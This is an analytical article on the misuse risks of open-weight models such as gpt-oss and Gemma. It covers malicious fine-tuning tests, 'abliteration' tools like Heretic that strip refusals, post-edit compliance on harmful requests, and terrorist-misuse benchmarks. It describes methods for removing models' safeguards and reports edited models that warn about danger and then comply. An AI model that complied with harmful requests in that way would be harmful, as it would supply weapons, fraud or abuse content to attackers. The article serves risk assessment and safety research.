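A harder test used five cyber ranges, small simulated networks in which the model had to plan an attack and carry out several steps in sequence. OpenAI rated four of them easy and one medium, and expected a human professional to solve them all. Without hints, every model scored 0%, including o3 and every version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imply that some models succeeded with hints, but according to the model card, none did. The zeros are good evidence that gpt-oss couldn't run such an operation alone in August 2025. But a model that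 fails at the last step gets the same score as one that completes none of the attack, so the results don't show how close gpt-oss was to succeeding or whether the training had brought it closer.

Removing refusals made no difference in cybersecurity because the original gpt-oss never refused these tests. The challenges are standard training exercises with nothing openly harmful about them, and OpenAI's closed o3 refused them only 0.7% of the time. The released model's scores therefore already fairly measured what it could do. In biology, gpt-oss scored 0% on the test it refused, so nearly any answer would have raised its score.

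Browsing, the other main source of improvement in biology, didn't help either. Even after training with it, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time and found useful information by browsing only 4% of the time. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools, ignoring hints, and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. These weaknesses affect any long task, and training on a few hundred security exercises did little to fix them.

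The team also tried to raise the score by training gpt-oss on successful solutions from an early version of o3, and by having it generate several possible actions at each step and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

They also asked what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly. They used a formula for the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in k attempts:

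share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α describes how much each further attempt helps. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower α means the model tends to fail in the same way each time, so repeating the attempt helps less. For example, if p is 10%, it would take about 13 independent attempts to reach a 75% chance of at least one success. With α at 0.5, it would take about 173.

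Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula to gpt-oss's results and estimated that it would take 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. Because this is an extrapolation, the exact number means little, but the order of magnitude is useful. Hundreds of attempts could be practical for a well-funded attacker who searches published software for flaws on a private machine. That many attempts would be much riskier against a live system, where repeated failures could alert the defenders.

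### OpenAI's two conclusions

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with the company's best methods. The evidence is strongest in cybersecurity, where every version failed the cyber ranges. In biology, the conclusion depends on the view that a novice needs the troubleshooting skills the model lacked, and on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below High.

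Its second conclusion is that the release has a small marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to the risk from models already available. OpenAI gave this question more weight than it had for closed models because it can do little about an open model after release. It found that on most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so the release was unlikely to greatly expand what people could do with open models.

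The MFT gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance if OpenAI had decided on the release a month or two earlier, when DeepSeek R1 was the main rival. It beat R1 by about three to five points on SecureBio's tests, even when R1 could browse. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI's work was under way, too late for SecureBio to include them, so OpenAI ran its own comparison and found both competitive with the MFT gpt-oss.

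A low marginal risk is also not enough by itself. If each of ten releases beat the previous one by three points, none would look like a significant advance, but together they would add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn against this gradual climb and recommend that developers judge absolute risk as well. The absolute threshold stops the sequence, because a model that crosses it fails the test however close its rivals are.

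Wallace and colleagues present their study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, as one contribution to the release decision, alongside judgements about likely attackers and available safeguards. The original abstract says the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release. The abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, instead concludes that the "net new harm" from the release is limited. The study measured only the model's test scores, but real-world harm also depends on how people use the model.

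### What Google has published about Gemma

Google's own threshold is the Critical Capability Level, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines as a level at which a frontier model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Google DeepMind's safety report on the closed model Gemini 3 Pro lists four areas of risk that the framework covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine learning research; and harmful manipulation.

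The definition suits open-weight models well. It is based on what a model could do without mitigations, so a proper test can't count a refusal as a lack of capability. A closed Gemini model that reached a Critical Capability Level could still be safe enough to offer if Google put strong filters and monitoring around it. Google can't impose those on a downloaded copy of Gemma, so reaching the level would be a much stronger reason not to release Gemma.

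It is less clear how far Google applies the framework to Gemma. Google DeepMind describes the framework as a system for its "most powerful foundation models", and Gemma models are smaller models related to Gemini. Google published a dedicated report assessing Gemini 3 Pro against the framework but does not appear to have published one for Gemma 3 or Gemma 4.

When Google launched Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said the models' improved science skills had prompted it to test whether people could misuse them to make harmful substances, and that the results indicated a low level of risk. The tests included multiple-choice questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and Google judged the models' knowledge of these subjects to be low. Models rarely refuse multiple-choice questions, so refusals probably didn't distort the result much. But such questions don't test what Gemma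 3 would do with a search tool, or after someone had trained it further to cause harm.

Google's published safety results for Gemma 4 mainly concern the released model's behaviour. Google reported "minimal policy violations" from tests that left the trained refusals in place. Wallace and colleagues criticised this kind of measurement in the case of the first Gemma. The safety paragraph on Google's product page for Gemma 4 covers only the security of the company's infrastructure, and mentions no dangerous-capability tests or Critical Capability Level.

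Google does not appear to have published tests of Gemma 3 or Gemma 4 with refusals removed, or any equivalent of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, though it may have run such tests privately. Developers commission them for closed models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, covers a version of the OpenAI model without its learned refusals or external safeguards.

An indirect argument could still support Google's decision. If a larger Gemini model is below a Critical Capability Level, a smaller, weaker Gemma should be too. OpenAI reasoned the same way from o3 to gpt-oss. The argument works only if Google measures Gemini without its refusals and safeguards, and if Gemini is still stronger than a Gemma that an outsider has trained for a particular harmful task. OpenAI checked the second condition by training gpt-oss and comparing it with o3. Google has published no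 such comparison for Gemma.

OpenAI's results also can't replace the missing tests, because Gemma 4 is a newer and in some ways more capable model. On Google's own chart, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scores 1451 and the larger gpt-oss scores 1354 on Arena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. A gap of that size means that people would prefer Gemma's answer about 64% of the time. Arena doesn't measure dangerous capability. Gemma 4 also accepts images, so it lacks the text-only limitation that OpenAI cited for gpt-oss. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models have narrowed their cybersecurity gap with the most advanced models since 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind.

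Outsiders can run the missing tests on Gemma 4 because its weights are public. The results could inform Google's next release, but they would come too late to affect this one.

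## The case that losing refusals is itself the danger

OpenAI's worst-case test measures the most a model can do, and some critics argue that such a test misses much of what makes a refusal-removed model dangerous. Adam Hadley, who directs a counter-terrorism non-profit in London, treats capability as the limit on how much harm a model could help someone do, and willingness as the limit on how much of that help a particular user gets. Removing a model's refusals can therefore make it more dangerous without making it more capable.

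OpenAI draws the same distinction, which is why it removed gpt-oss's refusals before measuring what the model could do. The disagreement is mostly about harms below OpenAI's High threshold for severe harm. Making a convincing fake login page or helping someone plan a small attack takes much less capability than that. A model well below the threshold may still be able to do these things, in which case its refusal is the only safeguard in a downloaded copy.

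Some answers are harmful whether or not they are accurate, such as a story that sexualises a child. Any model that writes fluently can produce such a story, so the danger in these cases comes entirely from losing the refusal.

### What the Financial Times and Alice found

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety, reported on two altered models. The Irish Times reprinted the Financial Times' account as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. A modified version of Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing payment details, and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. The Financial Times also used Heretic to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered Llama answered questions the original had refused, including one about the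 toxicity of a poison.

The test is good evidence that removing refusals is easy and that the altered models will discuss subjects their developers tried to block. It didn't measure whether the answers were correct, whether a search engine would have given the same information, or whether anyone could have used them to do harm. Toxicity figures appear in ordinary reference works, so the answer to the poison question may have added nothing to what a reader could look up. The newspaper doesn't report how many questions it asked or what share the models answered.

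Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the newspaper that stripping out safety features once took "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, Heretic's author, gave figures that support this. He said he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release, and that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, with 13 million downloads. The 3,500 probably includes compressed copies, because the 10a Labs census found about that many original refusal-removed models made by all methods up to March.

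Google replied that "abliteration is a known technical challenge facing all open models", which largely concedes the critics' point. It also said that its open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch to help prevent such examples. Those evaluations address the criticism only if they covered models with their refusals removed, and Google does not appear to have published any that did.

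Meta declined to comment, but The Irish Times quotes a person close to the company who gave much the same defence as OpenAI. The person said Meta assesses a model's capabilities before release and withholds any version that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards. Like OpenAI's threshold, that rule leaves out most fraud and most small-scale violence.

### Alice's measurements

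Alice had already run its own larger test. In *One Pass to Break Them All*, Orr (2026) used Heretic to remove refusals from five ordinary models, including the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and gave each model 110 openly harmful requests before and after the edit. Compliance rose from 5.8% to 98.0%. Some models had refused more consistently than others at the start, but all five ended between 96% and 100%, so stronger refusal training gave no visible protection.

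These rates show how much removing refusals alone can matter. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, both before and after the edit. Out of 100 harmful requests, the original would give about three correct answers and the edited copy would give 49. The user would get about 17 times as much correct information, even though the model's knowledge had not changed. If none of the answers were correct, the user would get no correct information from either version.

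Orr didn't measure which of these cases is closer to the truth. He acknowledges that he tested only whether the models complied, and a detailed answer can still be wrong or useless. He also cut each response off at 512 tokens, usually fewer than 400 English words, which leaves little room for a complete procedure. An AI model graded the responses and a person audited the grades, but the study reports no attempt to run any of the code. The company's publicity goes further than this evidence allows. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) claims that any teenager can now download such a model and immediately get detailed instructions for making drugs or explosives.

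The altered models often first warned that the content was dangerous, then supplied it anyway. Orr concludes that recognising a harmful request and refusing it are separable functions. Arditi and colleagues had left open whether the refusal direction represents refusal or something closer to harm. If the edit had erased the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the warnings should have disappeared too. The remaining warnings suggest that the edit mainly breaks the link between recognising harm and declining to help, though a model may also produce such warnings as a learned pattern, without recognising harm.

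### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

The most detailed version of the critics' case rests on a pilot benchmark from Hadley's organisation, announced in Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The team graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Each request was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no attempt to get round a refusal. The requests covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse the team had listed. Tech Against Terrorism calls the results a conservative floor because a real user could rephrase a question or ask it again.

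The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they opened with a refusal but then gave the content. The team judged that around a third of all responses gave real uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could easily find by searching the web.

Two of the 27 models had lost their safety training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If the team spread its requests evenly, each model received about 92, and the two rates differ by about ten answers. Hadley describes both in his notes as community-made derivatives of open-weight models, available from mainstream download sites at the time. He doesn't name them or the models they came from, so readers can't tell whether either derives from gpt-oss or Gemma. His list of developers in the pilot includes OpenAI but not Google, though it ends with "many others".

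Those two models contribute little to the pilot's main result. They produced about 7% of the responses, so even if all their answers had given real uplift, uplift from models with intact safety training would still make up at least a quarter of all responses. Tech Against Terrorism also reports that two unmodified Mistral models ranked near the stripped ones, at the bottom of the table. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence that ordinary refusals are unreliable than that removing them creates a new danger.

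The team also varied the stated purpose of each request. When it changed from causing harm to research, with the technical content unchanged, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. An attacker has no reason to be honest about his purpose, so 42% is the better baseline for judging what he gains from a model with its refusals removed. From that baseline, removing refusals roughly doubles the number of answers he gets. That increase is large, but much smaller than the rise from 5.8% to 98.0% in Alice's test, where many of the requests stated a violent purpose.

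How much an attacker gains from a stripped model also depends on the subject, with the largest gain where the original model refused most often. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons. They complied with roughly two thirds of requests about avoiding detection and planning operations, so the unmodified model would usually have helped with much of the practical work of a plot.

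### Whether a search engine would do as well

Hadley's team tried to test a common objection to this kind of finding, that the information is on the internet anyway. For each request, the team used an AI agent to run equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could find in a comparable time, and graded the model's answer against that. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public material, and nine gave content that the team judged accurate and usable.

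This is better evidence than a compliance rate because it compares the model with what a competent person could find by searching for a limited time. But a single answer was enough to put a model among the 15, so the count doesn't show how often a user would get such help. A novice who searches badly would also gain more from the model than the competent person would, while someone who spends months on a plot would gain less because they would have far longer to search.

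Hadley also thinks the objection rests on a misunderstanding of what a chatbot adds. Unlike a published manual, a model can adapt the material, fill in gaps and answer the reader's next question. He argues that the objection assumes the harm must come from a single disclosure that enables someone to build a weapon they otherwise couldn't. For someone radicalising alone, he expects the harm to build up over a long conversation, as the model corrects mistakes, removes doubts and gives the impression that someone takes the project seriously.

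This seems plausible, especially the part about encouragement, which any comparison with a search engine would miss. The pilot can't confirm it because every conversation ended after one answer. Testing whether many small pieces of help add up to a completed attack would require controlled studies of people using the models.

### Why private access might suit violent groups

An open-weight model is already private with its refusals in place, but removing them makes that privacy more useful to someone with a plan to hide. Hadley points out that a model without refusals on a personal computer keeps no record for a company to inspect, and that no provider can withdraw it.

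Scholars of terrorism have often warned against exaggerating this kind of threat. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticise a tendency to portray violent extremists as quick and skilled adopters of new technology. Other sceptics argue that terrorists have usually preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley agrees with most of this, but argues that the preference for simple tools is a reason to worry more about a stripped model that runs on a laptop, because such a model now has all four qualities.

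The argument fits gpt-oss and Gemma well because both families include models that run on a laptop, but it fits the most powerful open-weight models less well. Hadley concedes that a model such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, is too large to run on home hardware. He expects that someone could offer a version without refusals as an online service from a permissive country, but the provider could log users' requests or cut them off. For now, an attacker with ordinary means can't get both the most privacy and the most capability.

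He also argues that a handful of people with a laptop can now assemble capabilities that until recently required an intelligence service. At least for gpt-oss, the evidence is against this, because every version failed OpenAI's tests on simulated networks. A copy with its refusals removed would give a small group an assistant that doesn't refuse, but not one that could run such an intrusion on its own.

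Tech Against Terrorism says it has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an operational assistant in terrorism or mass violence, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases suggest that attackers use AI, but they don't show that AI made the attacks possible. The organisation also doesn't say in its statement whether any of the tools was a refusal-removed model. Finding few such models would prove little, because investigators can ask a company for a suspect's chat history but may find nothing if the suspect used a private copy of a model and deleted it.

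### Legitimate uses and the critics' demands

Refusals also stop people with good reasons to ask. A security tester hired to break into a company's network needs much of the same code as a criminal, and a model can't check which of them is asking. According to heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026), the start-up Abliteration AI makes money from models without refusals, which helps security teams but also creates new risks of misuse. Some researchers want such models to study bias or simulate human behaviour. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that people could use downloadable models for "great things and terrible things".

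GitHub, which hosts Heretic, told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports active attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits defenders. This is a reasonable argument for hosting security tools, but a weaker one for hosting a program that removes all of a model's refusals at once, including refusals to sexualise children, which no security tester needs to remove.

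Hadley doesn't want to ban open-weight models and calls them among the most valuable developments in the field. Tech Against Terrorism wants governments to track the spread of models stripped of refusals and treat it as a major national-security concern. Hadley also wants companies that host models to check customers who run stripped ones at scale. In the longer run, he hopes for models in which refusal and capability are so closely linked that removing one destroys the other, though he says no developer has convincingly shown how to build one.

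Ethayarajh doubts that filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, is enough. He told the Financial Times that filtering could leave models "naive" and unable to detect malicious use.

Hadley's most immediate demand is that developers try to remove their own models' refusals before release and publish the results. He says he knows of no major open-weight model whose developer has done this. OpenAI did most of it when it tested malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss, so his complaint applies better to Gemma, though OpenAI's tests covered biology and cybersecurity rather than terrorism as a whole.

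## Whether the derivatives can do more than the originals

To find out whether a derivative has gained a capability, a tester has to give it and the original the same tasks, tools and token budget (the limit on how much text a model can write). The tester then has to sort the results into refusals, failed attempts and successes. Many published comparisons don't separate these. A compliance rate doesn't measure the quality of the answers, and an ordinary benchmark score counts a refusal as a wrong answer.

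Removing refusals can raise a model's score even if it does no better on the tasks it attempts. Its success rate on attempted tasks can also change without any change in skill, because the tasks the original refused may be harder or easier than the ones it attempted.

An upper limit on what the original could score without refusals avoids that problem. Suppose the original solves 40 tasks out of 100, refuses 30 and fails the other 30. If it could have solved every task it refused, it would score 70 without refusals. A derivative that scores well above 70 must be solving some tasks that the original tried and failed, so it has gained skill. One that scores 65 may only have stopped refusing.

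The limit doesn't help when the original refuses everything, as gpt-oss did on one of OpenAI's biology tests, because willingness alone could then explain any score the derivative gets. The tester could instead find out what the original can do by asking harmless questions that require the same knowledge, or by using jailbreaks, though these can make a model's answers worse. Young cites an experiment with models trained to refuse harmless subjects, in which jailbreaks got past the refusals but cut accuracy by as much as 92%. A derivative might therefore do better than a jailbroken original without having gained any ability.

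### A test that counts refusals separately

The clearest test of this kind is in *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026), which used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's family of code-writing models, rather than Gemma or gpt-oss. The study asked each model to rewrite 70 safe Python programs, adding a particular, well-known security flaw to each. The aim was to produce examples for training software that detects such flaws.

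The researchers ran every task three times before abliteration and three times after, with the same prompts. The code to be rewritten came from two collections, one of longer web applications and one of short snippets. Three code scanners checked the rewritten code, and two of the researchers reviewed everything that any scanner flagged.

| Model size, in billions of parameters | Programs | Refused before | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
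|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Longer | 0% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3 | Short | 6.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 7 | Longer | 73.3% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 7 | Short | 4.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 14 | Longer | 100% | 0% | 88.3% |
| 14 | Short | 100% | 0% | 96.7% |

The original 14-billion-parameter model refused every request, so its score alone would have suggested that it couldn't do the task. After abliteration, it nearly always succeeded. The smallest model rarely refused to begin with, so abliteration left its scores about the same. When it failed, it sometimes copied the safe program and added only a comment, and sometimes changed the wrong part of the code.

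On the longer programs, the middle model refused 44 of 60 attempts before the edit and succeeded in 13 of the other 16, or 81%. Afterwards it succeeded in 54 of 60, or 90%. The difference may be chance, because the 81% is based on only 16 attempts. Nearly all of the 68-point rise in the overall score came from tasks that the model had previously refused. In all six rows of the table, greater willingness alone could explain the score after the edit.

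Carleo and colleagues conclude that removing refusals unlocks ability a model already has but "does not create capability that is missing." For the largest model, this conclusion depends partly on how abliteration works, because the original never tried the task and they couldn't observe what it would have done. Abliteration only removes directions from the model's internal activity, so it seems unlikely to have taught the model to write flawed code.

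The study covers one family of models and one simple flaw, and adding a known flaw to a program is much easier than finding an unknown one in someone else's. The researchers checked each edited model for damage and would have redone any edit that failed, so their results apply to careful abliteration. People who publish derivatives may not run such checks.

### What abliteration does to Gemma 4

The most detailed figures for Gemma 4 come from one practitioner. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares Google's 12-billion-parameter model with 12 public derivatives, chosen for being popular and recent. Ten are abliterations. The other two are adapters, small sets of fine-tuned weights that a user loads on top of the original model. The practitioner gave each model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and had another AI model judge whether it complied. The practitioner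 also ran the same general benchmarks on all 13 models. The table below includes MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge and reasoning, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Measure | Original | Change in the ten abliterations, in points | Change in the two adapters, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 21.0% | +24.8 to +68.8 | +2.8 and +58.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 50.0% | −22.4 to 0 | −0.1 and −1.8 |
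| GPQA | 38.9% | −8.1 to +0.5 | −1.5 and +2.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 62.2% | −17.2 to −2.0 | −1.6 and −3.6 |
| GSM8K, all problems | 82.0% | −28.8 to +1.4 | −0.8 and −0.5 |
| GSM8K, finished answers only | 88.7% | −2.7 to +1.9 | 0 and +0.2 |

The derivatives answered between 23.8% and 89.8% of the harmful requests, but none scored higher than its original on MMLU-Pro. The largest gain on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, was 2.5 points. The scores fit a test of 198 questions, the length of GPQA's hardest set, so that gain is five more correct answers and could easily be chance. All 12 derivatives scored lower than their originals on TruthfulQA. The older models that Arditi and colleagues edited also scored lower on that test after editing.

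Across the ten abliterations, a model's compliance rate was almost unrelated to its change on MMLU-Pro (the correlation is about 0.1). Five of the ten lost two points or less on that test, and all five still complied at least twice as often as the original. So refusals can be removed without heavy damage, and a model that has lost a lot of ability isn't necessarily more compliant.

Substantial damage showed up mostly on academic tests. The worst-affected model lost an average of 12.0 points on academic benchmarks and 2.6 on tests of everyday reasoning. A badly edited model could therefore seem fine in conversation but be much worse at technical work.

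On the multiple-choice tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the models had to answer without thinking first, which lowered their scores by roughly 25 points compared with Google's published figures. The comparison between models is still fair because all 13 took the tests the same way, but it doesn't show whether an edit has damaged the long reasoning that Gemma 4 uses on hard problems.

### When a model doesn't finish thinking

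GSM8K was the only benchmark on which Gemma could reason before answering, and its results show how easily a tester can mistake unfinished reasoning for lost ability. A reasoning model sometimes repeats itself until it reaches its token limit without giving an answer, which ordinary scoring counts as wrong.

The original left 7.6% of the problems unfinished and scored 82.0% overall. One derivative left 24.0% unfinished and scored 66.9%. It was right on 88.0% of the problems it finished, against 88.7% for the original, so its lower score doesn't by itself show a serious loss of mathematical ability. The most extreme derivative left 38.2% unfinished and scored only 53.1%, but got 86.0% of its finished answers right.

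Abliterlitics treats the score on finished answers as the better measure of ability. This is partly right, because the edits seem to have left the models' arithmetic mostly intact while making it harder for them to stop generating. But the problems a model finishes may be the easier ones, so its score on them may overstate its ability. A larger token budget might let some of the unfinished attempts succeed, or might only make the loops longer.

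A model that fails to answer a quarter of the time is worse for the user, whatever the cause. The user can rerun a short problem, but one endless loop may ruin an entire attempt at a long, multi-step task. The practitioner didn't test such tasks, so the near-normal scores on finished answers are weak evidence that a derivative would still work as an agent.

### Evidence from other models

Other studies also find that the damage is usually small but occasionally severe. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four abliteration tools and measured capability on a few of the edited models. Changes in GSM8K score ranged from +1.51 to −18.81 points, depending on the tool and model. The typical sampling error was between 1.2 and 1.4 points, so the gain may be due to chance, but the 18.81-point loss, about a quarter of the model's score, is much too large for that.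 Two of the tools lowered the score by less than 0.3 points on average across three models.

Young's later and larger study covers 42 edited versions of ten models, including the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The average change across five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and coding ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. Young also tested eight derivatives published by other people. Four of these refused less often than any edit Young had made of the same original, and their average scores stayed within a point of the original's. Young ran all of these tests with the models' reasoning mode switched off.

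In another edit of the larger Gemma 4, Young adjusted a standard method to suit the way Gemma rescales its internal activity. The adjusted method removed 19.9 percentage points more refusals than the standard one, but the model's average score fell by 21.4 points, and its score on one of the coding tests fell by 53.0.

The editing tool did not detect this. While searching for a good edit, it estimates damage from how much the edit changes the first token of the model's replies to harmless requests. The failed edit was within Young's limit for this measure. Across 56 edited models, the measure had almost no correlation with the change in capability. A publisher who relies on the tool's figures can therefore release a badly damaged model without knowing it.

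*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) found smaller losses on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, in 24 edited models that included three sizes of Gemma 3. The largest loss was 2.8 points, and no other model's score changed by more than 0.6 points. The edits left many refusals in place, so these results are weak evidence of what a more thorough edit would do.

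Someone looking for a model to misuse can avoid the damaged ones, so the smallest losses matter more than the average loss. In each of these studies, at least some edited models kept nearly all of the ability the researchers measured. Developers therefore cannot rely on damage from abliteration as a safeguard.

Abliteration also shows no sign of adding ability. The few gains are small, and greater willingness to answer may explain some of them. Young gave the models 350 harmless requests, some worded to resemble dangerous ones, and 41 of the 42 edited models refused significantly fewer than their originals did. A user who often met needless refusals might well find the edited model more capable, even though its underlying ability was the same.

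### How miscounted refusals distort the comparison

Separating willingness from ability depends on counting refusals correctly. The simplest way is to search each response for phrases such as "I cannot". This counts a response as a refusal if it gives a warning and then complies, and as compliance if it avoids the usual phrases but provides nothing useful.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of labelling responses with human judgement. Two people labelled the same 200 responses and agreed on 195 of them. Keyword matching correlated at about 0.75 with the human labels, and a judge built on OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 at about 0.98. With gpt-oss as the judge, the correlation was negative. The sample covered 20 models but only ten prompts, so it can't give a precise error rate for any of the methods.

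Keyword counts can look accurate on average and still be wrong for individual models. In Young's larger study, they differed from an AI judge by only 0.5 points across all 42 edited models combined, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For a single model, the typical difference was 7 points. In the Gemma 4 comparison, Abliterlitics found that keyword matching put one derivative's compliance 13.3 points below the judge's figure and another's 8.0 points above it. No human checked the judges in either study, so either method could be wrong where they disagree.

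An error in the refusal count can look like a change in ability. Suppose a derivative solves 40 tasks out of 100. If the tester counts 10 refusals, the derivative's success rate on the tasks it attempted is 40 out of 90, or 44%. If the true number is 30, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. Compared with an original that succeeds 44% of the time, the derivative would seem no better under the first count and considerably better under the second.

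Even an accurate count of refusals doesn't measure the quality of the other responses. In the main part of Young's study, a second classifier judged only about three quarters of the non-refusals to be harmful. Many of the rest presumably didn't address the request or were too general to be harmful.

The Gemma 4 comparison has a related problem, because its judge read each model's hidden reasoning as well as its final answer. One derivative gave no final answer to 80 of the 400 harmful requests, but the judge counted only 41 refusals. At least 39 of the responses it classed as compliant therefore had no final answer.

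Publishers' own figures need particular caution. Young describes a derivative of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 whose model card listed no refusals in 100 test requests. Two attempts to repeat the edit with the same default settings left 59 and 63 refusals. A public model made with those defaults refused 26.4% of the requests in a separate, more varied test. The publisher may have reported its result accurately, but a tool that searches for the edit with the fewest refusals on one set of requests will tend to produce a model that refuses less on that set than on others.

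### What fine-tuning can add

David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, compared refusal removal with fine-tuning on three small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters). They tested each model on 30 defensive security tasks, such as repairing flawed code or working out what a software patch fixes, and on ten requests for clear misuse, which a safe model should still refuse.

The researchers removed refusals by erasing the refusal direction while the model was running, without changing its weights. As a check, they did the same with a random direction. They made the fine-tuned version by training adapters on 240 examples of security tasks. The table gives averages for the three models, with the security score on a scale from 0 to 1.

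| Version | Security score | Security tasks refused | Misuse requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 17% | 10% |
| Random direction erased | 0.47 | 11% | 10% |
| Refusal direction erased | 0.50 | 11% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.87 | 0% | 13% |

Erasing the refusal direction made the models much more willing to help with misuse but hardly better at security work. They answered 14 in 30 misuse requests, up from three in 30, while their security score rose by only 0.04. Even that gain is doubtful, because in an earlier trial with fewer tasks, the same kind of edit lowered the same three models' security scores by 0.08 to 0.12. Erasing a random direction also reduced refusals on the security tasks as much as erasing the refusal direction did.

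Fewer refusals can't fully explain the gain from fine-tuning. The original models scored 0.46 and refused 17% of the tasks. Even if they had answered every refused task perfectly, they would have scored only 0.63. The fine-tuned models scored 0.87, so at least 0.24 of that score must come from better answers to tasks the originals attempted.

Some of that improvement may have been in how the answers were written. David and Gervais generated the training examples themselves and scored the answers with fixed rules, so the models may partly have learned to write answers that score well under those rules. A small separate test ran the repaired code to see whether it worked, and the result was much less dramatic. The original passed one of four tasks and the fine-tuned version passed two.

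Adapters intended to suppress refusals also scored 0.87, probably because they too learned from 240 examples of security work. Training meant only to remove a model's refusals may therefore also improve its skill at a particular kind of task, if the examples contain good answers to it. Conversely, the adapters trained on security tasks stopped refusing such work altogether, but they answered only slightly more of the misuse requests than the original models did.

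Results from such small models may not carry over to gpt-oss or the larger Gemmas. A model with 3 billion parameters or fewer has a lot of room to improve on ordinary security tasks, and a few hundred examples can help it considerably. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a similar number of hacking challenges (264), its score on the professional ones barely changed.

### A Gemma adapter labelled for cybersecurity

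One of the two adapters in the Gemma 4 comparison has "cybersec" in its name, which might suggest that it was trained to add hacking skills. The original Gemma answered 7 of HarmBench's 67 cybercrime requests, and with this adapter it answered 24. Abliterlitics describes the newly answered requests as mostly technical ones of the kind security testers deal with.

The adapter raised the overall compliance rate only slightly, from 21.0% to 23.8%, because the model answered 17 more cybercrime requests but 18 fewer requests to reproduce copyrighted text. It also answered seven more requests for misinformation, so the effect was less confined to cybersecurity than the practitioner's description, "a surgical behavioural edit", implies.

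None of these figures measures skill at cybersecurity. On the general benchmarks, the adapted model lost no more than 1.6 points on any test, and its score on the mathematics problems it finished didn't change. The practitioner didn't test whether the model's code worked, or whether it could solve a security challenge that the original couldn't. The ten abliterations, which weren't specialised for cybersecurity, answered between 76% and 100% of the same 67 requests. The specialised adapter differed from them mainly in refusing more often.

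The adapter's training also suggests that it made Gemma more willing to answer rather than more capable. According to Abliterlitics, the publisher trained the adapter using a "teacher" model built with Heretic. If the teacher was an edited copy of the same Gemma model, its answers would mostly have contained information that Gemma could already produce. The published comparison doesn't describe the training examples in enough detail to rule out new material.

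A derivative also may not behave as labeled. The adapter's publisher distributes a version with the adapter already merged into Gemma's weights. Abliterlitics found that the changes were so small that rounding removed them during the merge, so it tested the adapter separately. Someone who downloaded the merged version might get a model that behaves almost exactly like the original.

### What remains unmeasured

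The Gemma results cover general ability and compliance, not dangerous skills. Neither Abliterlitics nor Young tested a Gemma derivative on troubleshooting laboratory work or breaking into a simulated network.

There is less evidence for gpt-oss, because none of the studies in this section measured the capability of a derivative. Young mentions an unreviewed report in which Heretic's author says his newer editing method works better than older ones on the smaller gpt-oss, but this concerns how well the method removes refusals. The best evidence on capability comes from OpenAI's versions with anti-refusal training, which kept their scores on general benchmarks.

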